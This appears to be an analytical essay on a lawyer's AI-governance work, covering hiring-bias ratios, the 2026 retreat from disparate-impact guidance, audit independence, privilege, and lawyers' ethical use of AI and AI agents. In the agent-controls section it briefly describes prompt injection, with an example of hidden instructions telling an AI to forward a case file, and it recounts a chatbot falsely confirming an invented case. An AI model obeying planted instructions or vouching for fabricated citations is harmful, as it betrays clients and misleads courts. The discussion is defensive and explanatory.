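The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). Four-fifths of 60 per cent is 48 per cent, so the software would have had to select eight more women to meet the benchmark.

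The gap needs an explanation because it is unlikely to be luck. If the software had picked 100 of the 200 applicants at random, a gap at least this wide would appear less than once in a hundred tries. If there were only ten men and ten women, and the software recommended six men and four women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but random picking would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three. Under the guidelines, a ratio below the benchmark may not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

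Passing the benchmark can also be misleading. Selection rates of 60 and 50 per cent give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but among thousands of applicants that difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The guidelines say that a gap small enough to pass may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. They also do not cover discrimination by age or disability, so software could pass for sex and race and still expose the employer to a claim from older applicants.

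The ratio also can't establish why the gap exists, whether anyone intended it or whether it is illegal. Those are questions for the lawyer. A Title VII claim over unequal results, known as a disparate-impact claim, has three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
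3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

If the software gives weight to unbroken employment, for instance, women who took time out to raise children may score lower. The 0.67 would then be much harder to defend without evidence from the employer that a gap in someone's work history predicts poor performance in that job.

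### The benchmark's standing in 2026

The four-fifths rule was always a guide for enforcement agencies, never a legal threshold. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines that contain it unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argued that the guidelines punish unequal results regardless of intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It wanted courts to presume that employers' requirements are related to the job, and to make applicants prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

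The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and applicants can still sue. But Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC, the main federal enforcer, had already decided to stop disparate-impact investigations. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected, warning of "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools. The agency planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rescission had been reported by early December.

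The invented employer still has reason to know its ratio of 0.67, because the disparate-impact rule is in the statute, which the EEOC cannot repeal, and some states and cities apply their own rules. New York City requires many employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the impact ratios, although it sets no pass mark. The employer would, however, lose an officially approved way to prove that its software is related to the job. Burt told the IAPP that legal thresholds are "the floor" for bias testing and that companies should build further tests on top, but by late 2026 companies could no longer be sure what the federal threshold was.

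### Building governance from existing law

Leong has long argued that companies shouldn't wait for AI statutes before they set up governance. According to ZwillGen's summary of her June 2025 interview with Kevin Werbach on the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*, she said companies can build on existing regulation, the expectations of their own industry, and an assessment of the risk in each context. Banking is a good example of industry expectations, since in 2011 US regulators told banks to have their statistical models checked by people who had not built them. Assessing the risk in each context matters because the same language model might draft advertisements in one department and summarise medical records in another.

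In 2022, she told Murph that a company must show its model complies with some fifty years of civil-rights precedent in employment, finance and housing. Consumer-protection law also applies. Zwillinger told Andrews that, whoever was in government, a central question for 2025 would be whether companies could substantiate their claims about AI.

Leong makes a strong case that companies have duties, but a weaker one about how they should meet them. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate, but it doesn't specify how many test conversations a recruitment chatbot needs. Leong partly concedes this, since she argued in the same interview that legal systems had not kept pace with the technology.

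The retreat from the Uniform Guidelines is a harder test of Leong's advice because it shows that old law can be as unsettled as new law. A company whose policy passes any ratio above 0.8 will have to rewrite it, unlike one whose policy requires someone to measure the gap and a lawyer to judge it under current law. Leong recommended something close to this more flexible policy when she told Andrews that companies with a governance structure can adapt their policies to the rules of particular jurisdictions, including the EU AI Act and state privacy and biometrics laws. By March 2026, the wait for new law was partly over. Announcing the second joint product, she said companies were adopting AI so quickly that it was hard to keep up with the assessment and documentation that current legislation requires.

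### Independence

An adviser who also sells testing may have reasons to go easy on a client or to recommend more testing than the client needs. ZwillGen's AI Division designs companies' governance, audits their models and offers them Luminos.AI's software. Burt runs Luminos.AI and is also a legal advisor at ZwillGen, according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt*. The March 2026 announcement describes Luminos.AI as an independent company and discloses that a ZwillGen affiliate has invested in it, but doesn't give the size of the stake.

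One reply is that a client who pays for private advice wants bad news early. A flattering bias test doesn't help an employer if a plaintiff's expert later finds the 0.67. Lawyers also owe clients duties that ordinary consultants don't, including a duty to deal openly with conflicts between a client's interests and their own. The announcement disclosed the investment, so clients can at least ask about it before they buy the software.

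This is a reasonable defence of the firm as an adviser. It is less convincing when the client shows the result to outsiders, who did not choose the auditor and cannot question it. Financial auditing has faced the same problem, and since 2002 US law has barred accounting firms from selling certain consulting services to public companies whose books they audit. New York City's rules likewise disqualify a bias auditor who helped develop the hiring tool or has a financial interest in its vendor. Testing by a private firm with proprietary processes also falls short of the independent, open testing that Leong had recommended to Congress for facial recognition. A company that wants the public to trust its audit would do better to have a second firm carry it out.

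### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court when their purpose is to get legal advice. This protection is part of what ZwillGen sells through the Law Library, which offers "automated and privileged assessments". The objection is that an employer could learn that its software rejects women at a much higher rate than men, keep the report secret and go on using the software, while the women it rejected would have no way of knowing.

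Without privilege, however, many companies might not test at all, since a plaintiff could demand any frank report of a problem. The National Law Review article advises employers to analyse their workforce data through lawyers, because an opponent can otherwise obtain a candid self-assessment. Privilege also protects less than its critics fear. It covers communications with the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still demand the records of who applied and whom the software recommended, and recalculate the ratio.

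That helps people who already suspect enough to sue. Others depend on laws that require publication, and those laws have gaps. A 2023 Cybersecurity Law Report article on New York City's audit law, with commentary from Leong's colleague Jey Kumarasamy, is titled "What Five Companies Published – and How Others Avoid It".

It is also unclear how far legal privilege covers automated testing. A court decides whether an assessment is privileged, regardless of how the software labels it, and will usually ask whether its main purpose was legal advice. Leong observes that companies now treat AI oversight as a critical business function. That could weaken their claims to privilege, because routine business checks aren't protected merely because a lawyer designed them. A company that shows a regulator a favourable report to prove that its software is fair may also lose the right to withhold other reports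 on the same subject. Lawyers often deal with this by preparing a factual report that the client can share and a separate, confidential memo of legal advice. The client then decides how much unfavourable information to include in the factual report.

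## Teaching lawyers and setting rules for their own use of AI

Leong also trains lawyers outside her own firm. D.C. Bar's speaker page and her other profiles list these roles, most of them without dates:

- IE University, Spain: adjunct teacher of AI and biometrics in the law school's executive programme. A course listing from her years at BNH.AI already connects her with IE.
- Penn State Law and George Mason: courses on privacy, security and AI law.
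- IAPP AI Governance Center: advisory board member, 2023–2026, according to her IAPP profile.
- AIGP certification: trainer for the IAPP's programme.
- IAPP's *AI in Legal Services Advisory Board*: member by autumn 2026. The board advises the association on its Legal AI Initiative, and its other members include lawyers from Meta, Mastercard and large law firms.
- D.C. Bar: co-teacher, with Patrick Hall, of a one-hour course on AI liabilities on 20 December 2022.

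The D.C. Bar course was for lawyers and policy staff without technical training. Leong told Murph that one of the biggest challenges for lawyers was getting software developers and legal staff to understand each other's needs. Privacy lawyers, for example, tell companies to collect only the data they need, while machine learning depends on very large amounts of data. She assured students that they could work through such problems a step at a time without being programmers.

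That course covered the AI that lawyers' clients use. By 2026 Leong was also teaching lawyers about the AI they use themselves, including in *AI in legal practice*, an online session with the IAPP's Caitlin Fennessy. Her fullest treatment of the subject is a guide she wrote for the IAPP that August, which her firm, ZwillGen, reprinted as *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (2026).

### From the technology to the rules

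Lawyers can follow the guide in four steps: understand the technology, apply the existing conduct rules, check for local differences, and add controls for systems that can act on their own.

Leong starts with the technology because, she writes, "You cannot govern what you don't understand". A large language model generates plausible text from patterns in its training data. Its output is a prediction, even when the surrounding software also searches a legal database. The best-known failure is hallucination, in which a model invents something, such as a court case. But a model can also misquote a real case, distort what the court decided, or draw a conclusion that its sources don't support. These errors are harder to find because the case exists.

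The second step is to apply the rules of professional conduct. Each state has its own, mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, and Leong picks out these:

- Competence (1.1): understand what a tool can and cannot do before using it.
- Confidentiality (1.6): keep client information from unauthorised exposure, including a vendor's use of it to train models.
- Supervision (5.1 and 5.3): oversee AI tools as carefully as the work of junior lawyers and other staff.
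- Candour to the court (3.3): answer for everything in a court filing.
- Reasonable fees (1.5): do not charge for hours that the software saved.

### Where the states differ

Leong counts at least 17 states and the District of Columbia with formal guidance on AI, and finds that they largely agree that the existing rules apply in full. She gives three examples of regional differences, but her summaries of two need correcting.

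Leong describes West Virginia as unusually strict because its Legal Ethics Opinion 24-01 requires written informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential data into a generative AI tool. According to slides by the West Virginia Office of Lawyer Disciplinary Counsel (2024), however, a lawyer should get the client's approval before using generative AI, whether or not the data is confidential. The consent must be informed, but it only "should" be confirmed in writing. A West Virginia lawyer who relied on Leong's summary might therefore fail to ask a client about research that involved no confidential facts. According to the slides, lawyers may also have to tell a client that they have decided not to use AI, if using it would benefit the client.

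Leong's second example is the Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024), which she says focuses heavily on marketing, though advertising is the last and shortest of its four main topics, after confidentiality, oversight and fees. The opinion requires a law firm's chatbot to identify itself as software, and forbids firms to claim that their AI is better than a competitor's unless the claim is objectively verifiable. Its advice on consent matters more to most lawyers. It recommends getting the client's informed consent before disclosing confidential information to an outside AI program, but requires no consent if the information stays inside the firm.

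California is more flexible. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer must consider telling the client about AI use, depending on the risks and the client's sophistication. Virginia, Leong's third example, differs mainly on fees.

### Controls for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries out the steps itself, for example by searching files, sending messages or submitting forms. Leong's concern is that a lawyer may catch a chatbot's bad answer before using it, whereas an agent can act on the answer before anyone has read it. She recommends five controls:

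- Least-privilege access: the agent can open only the files and programs that the task requires.
- Restricted external actions: it cannot freely contact people or systems outside the firm.
- Human approval: a person must agree before the agent files or sends anything.
- Logs: the system records what the agent did.
- A kill switch: someone can stop the agent reliably.

She also warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI in a web page or an email. For example, an opponent's document might contain invisible instructions for any AI that reads it to forward the case file.

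Leong writes that the need for these controls barely existed five years ago. That may be true of most law offices, but computer security specialists have recommended least privilege since the 1970s. Her list also includes a kill switch, which the State Bar of California guidance she cites does not mention. That guidance requires limits on access, monitoring, and a lawyer's review before anything reaches a court.

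Bar associations are still working out how to treat AI agents. Joe Stephens, who works for the legal services company Steno, argued in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the state's draft rules did not adequately address them. Two months after Leong's guide, the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a separate guideline for systems "authorized to act."

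### An invented citation

Suppose a lawyer has to answer a motion to dismiss and asks a chatbot for supporting cases. To protect her client's confidentiality under Rule 1.6, she first removes the client's name and other identifying facts, or chooses a tool whose terms forbid the vendor to keep or train on what she enters. The chatbot returns five cases, one of which does not exist, although it fits her argument perfectly and comes with a court, a date and a quotation.

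If she understands how the model works, she will treat all five cases as leads (Rule 1.1) and look each one up in a legal database. Asking the chatbot to confirm them isn't enough. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made this problem famous, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real, and it answered yes. She can't find the fifth case, so she deletes it and considers whether her argument holds without it. Then she reads the other four to check that the quotations are accurate and that the courts decided what the chatbot reported (Rule 3.3). If a junior colleague did the research, the supervising partner needs to know that someone made these checks (Rule 5.1).

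Suppose she gives the same task to an agent that has her login for the court's filing system, and tells it to draft and file the answer by five o'clock. The agent finds the same five cases, writes the brief and submits it. The judge and the opposing lawyers may be the first people to read the invented case. She must then correct the record, and the kill switch can't help because the agent has already filed the brief.

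With Leong's controls in place, the agent could read this client's file and search the database, but it would have no court login. It would only draft the brief, and the lawyer would check the cases and file it herself. If she found the invented case, the log would help her find out where it came from and whether the agent had used it in other clients' work. Of the five controls, limited access and human approval matter most here because they apply before any damage is done. But if the lawyer approves the brief without reading it, the result is the same as if the agent had filed it alone.

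### A billing example

Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend ten hours on a certain kind of motion. With AI she spends one hour on prompts and three on checking and rewriting. She also spent two hours learning the tool.

| Way of charging | Fee | Position in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, for time worked | 4 × $400 = $1,600 | Allowed, if the rate is reasonable |
| Hourly, for the old ten hours | 10 × $400 = $4,000 | Forbidden, since nobody worked six of the hours |
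| The same flat fee as before | $4,000, or $1,000 per hour worked | Not automatically unreasonable |
| A lower flat fee | $2,500, or $625 per hour worked | Easier to justify, since the client shares the saving |

The first two rows are uncontroversial and match Leong's summary of Rule 1.5. The third is disputed. In *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), the Supreme Court of Virginia approved the view that time is only one factor in a reasonable fee, and that a lawyer's skill in directing and checking AI may justify keeping the fee the same. The American Bar Association, by contrast, concluded in Opinion 512 that the time saved may make the fee unreasonable (The Daily Record, 2025).

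Opinion 512 doesn't let the lawyer charge a client for the two hours she spent learning about the tool, and the New York association takes the same view, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. In Virginia she couldn't bill those hours as time spent on the client's motion either, but she could cite the expertise she gained to help justify a flat fee.

Virginia's approach has the practical advantage of allowing a flat fee, which doesn't penalize lawyers for working faster. Under hourly billing, the lawyer loses $2,400 on each motion by doing so, which discourages the use of a helpful tool. But a client paying a flat fee may not know that the work now takes four hours, and so may not think to negotiate a lower fee. The Virginia opinion accepts that market rates might fall over time if efficiency improves dramatically. It also requires lawyers to explain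 their fees adequately, and notes that a client may need more explanation when AI has greatly reduced the time involved.

### Who is accountable

Leong's central claim is that professional accountability "remains entirely with the human", however sophisticated the software. This is right about professional discipline, because a court can fine a lawyer and a state can take away her licence, but neither can do anything comparable to a language model. In October 2026, for example, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI-generated citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

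But "the human" may be several people, who may not be equally accountable. The following month, a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

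The harm also extends beyond the lawyers at fault. The New York judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, which normally hurts the client as well as the lawyer. Opposing lawyers have to spend time looking for cases that don't exist. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) describes a draft opinion on whether lawyers must identify misstatements in an opposing lawyer's filing and tell the court, and when they must report that lawyer for discipline.

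Financial liability is a separate matter. A law firm might recover some of its losses from a software vendor if their contract allows it. In 2020 Leong told Congress that manufacturers, programmers and users might all share liability for a facial recognition error. Her position on lawyers is compatible with that testimony if "accountability" means the duty lawyers owe to clients and courts, but it would be misleading if it implied that vendors can never be liable.

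### Whether lawyers can check it all

Leong writes that lawyers cannot hand over their judgement to AI, but acknowledges that they may not realistically be able to do their jobs without it. If they use AI because there is too much work to do by hand, they may not have time to check the results.

Lawyers can usually check every citation in a brief. Thirty citations at ten minutes each take five hours, and software can quickly confirm that the cases exist, which leaves the lawyer more time to read them. Checking a large document review can take far longer. If an AI system sorts 100,000 documents and discards 80,000 as irrelevant, a lawyer who spent one minute on each of the 100,000 would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

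She could check a random sample instead. If she reads 500 of the discarded documents and finds no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.6 per cent. But 0.6 per cent of 80,000 is 480 documents, and one of them could decide the case. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on what is at stake and what the court or the other side has agreed to.

Omissions are a problem in legal research too. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told the Law Gazette that AI models may not have access to all the relevant case law, and that a lawyer can't tell what is missing without checking the original sources. He still thought the lawyer handling the case was responsible for the output.

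The Florida Bar compares AI to a paralegal, whose work a lawyer must review. The comparison is helpful because lawyers have always signed work they did not do themselves. It is less useful for deciding how much review is enough. A supervisor learns over time which assistants are careful, and a good assistant will admit to being unsure, but a language model may present an invented case as confidently as a real one.

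California's recent drafting shows how hard it is to write a rule for lawyers' use of AI. The state bar's first proposal, which LawNext covered in May in *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to check everything the software produced. The bar revised it after public comment. The new version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires professional judgement about all inputs and outputs, but explicitly requires verification only of the legal authorities a lawyer cites. Comments on it closed on 6 August.

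The revised draft is more realistic, since a lawyer can look up every case she cites but can't reread 80,000 documents. It also leaves more to the lawyer's judgement. The bar's separate guidance, which it approved in May, is still stricter. Under it, lawyers remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". A lawyer who takes that literally could not use AI for large document reviews, unless approving a tested process counts as approving its outputs. Leong's guide doesn't settle this question either. Her controls specify when a human must approve an agent's work, but not how much of it that person has to read.
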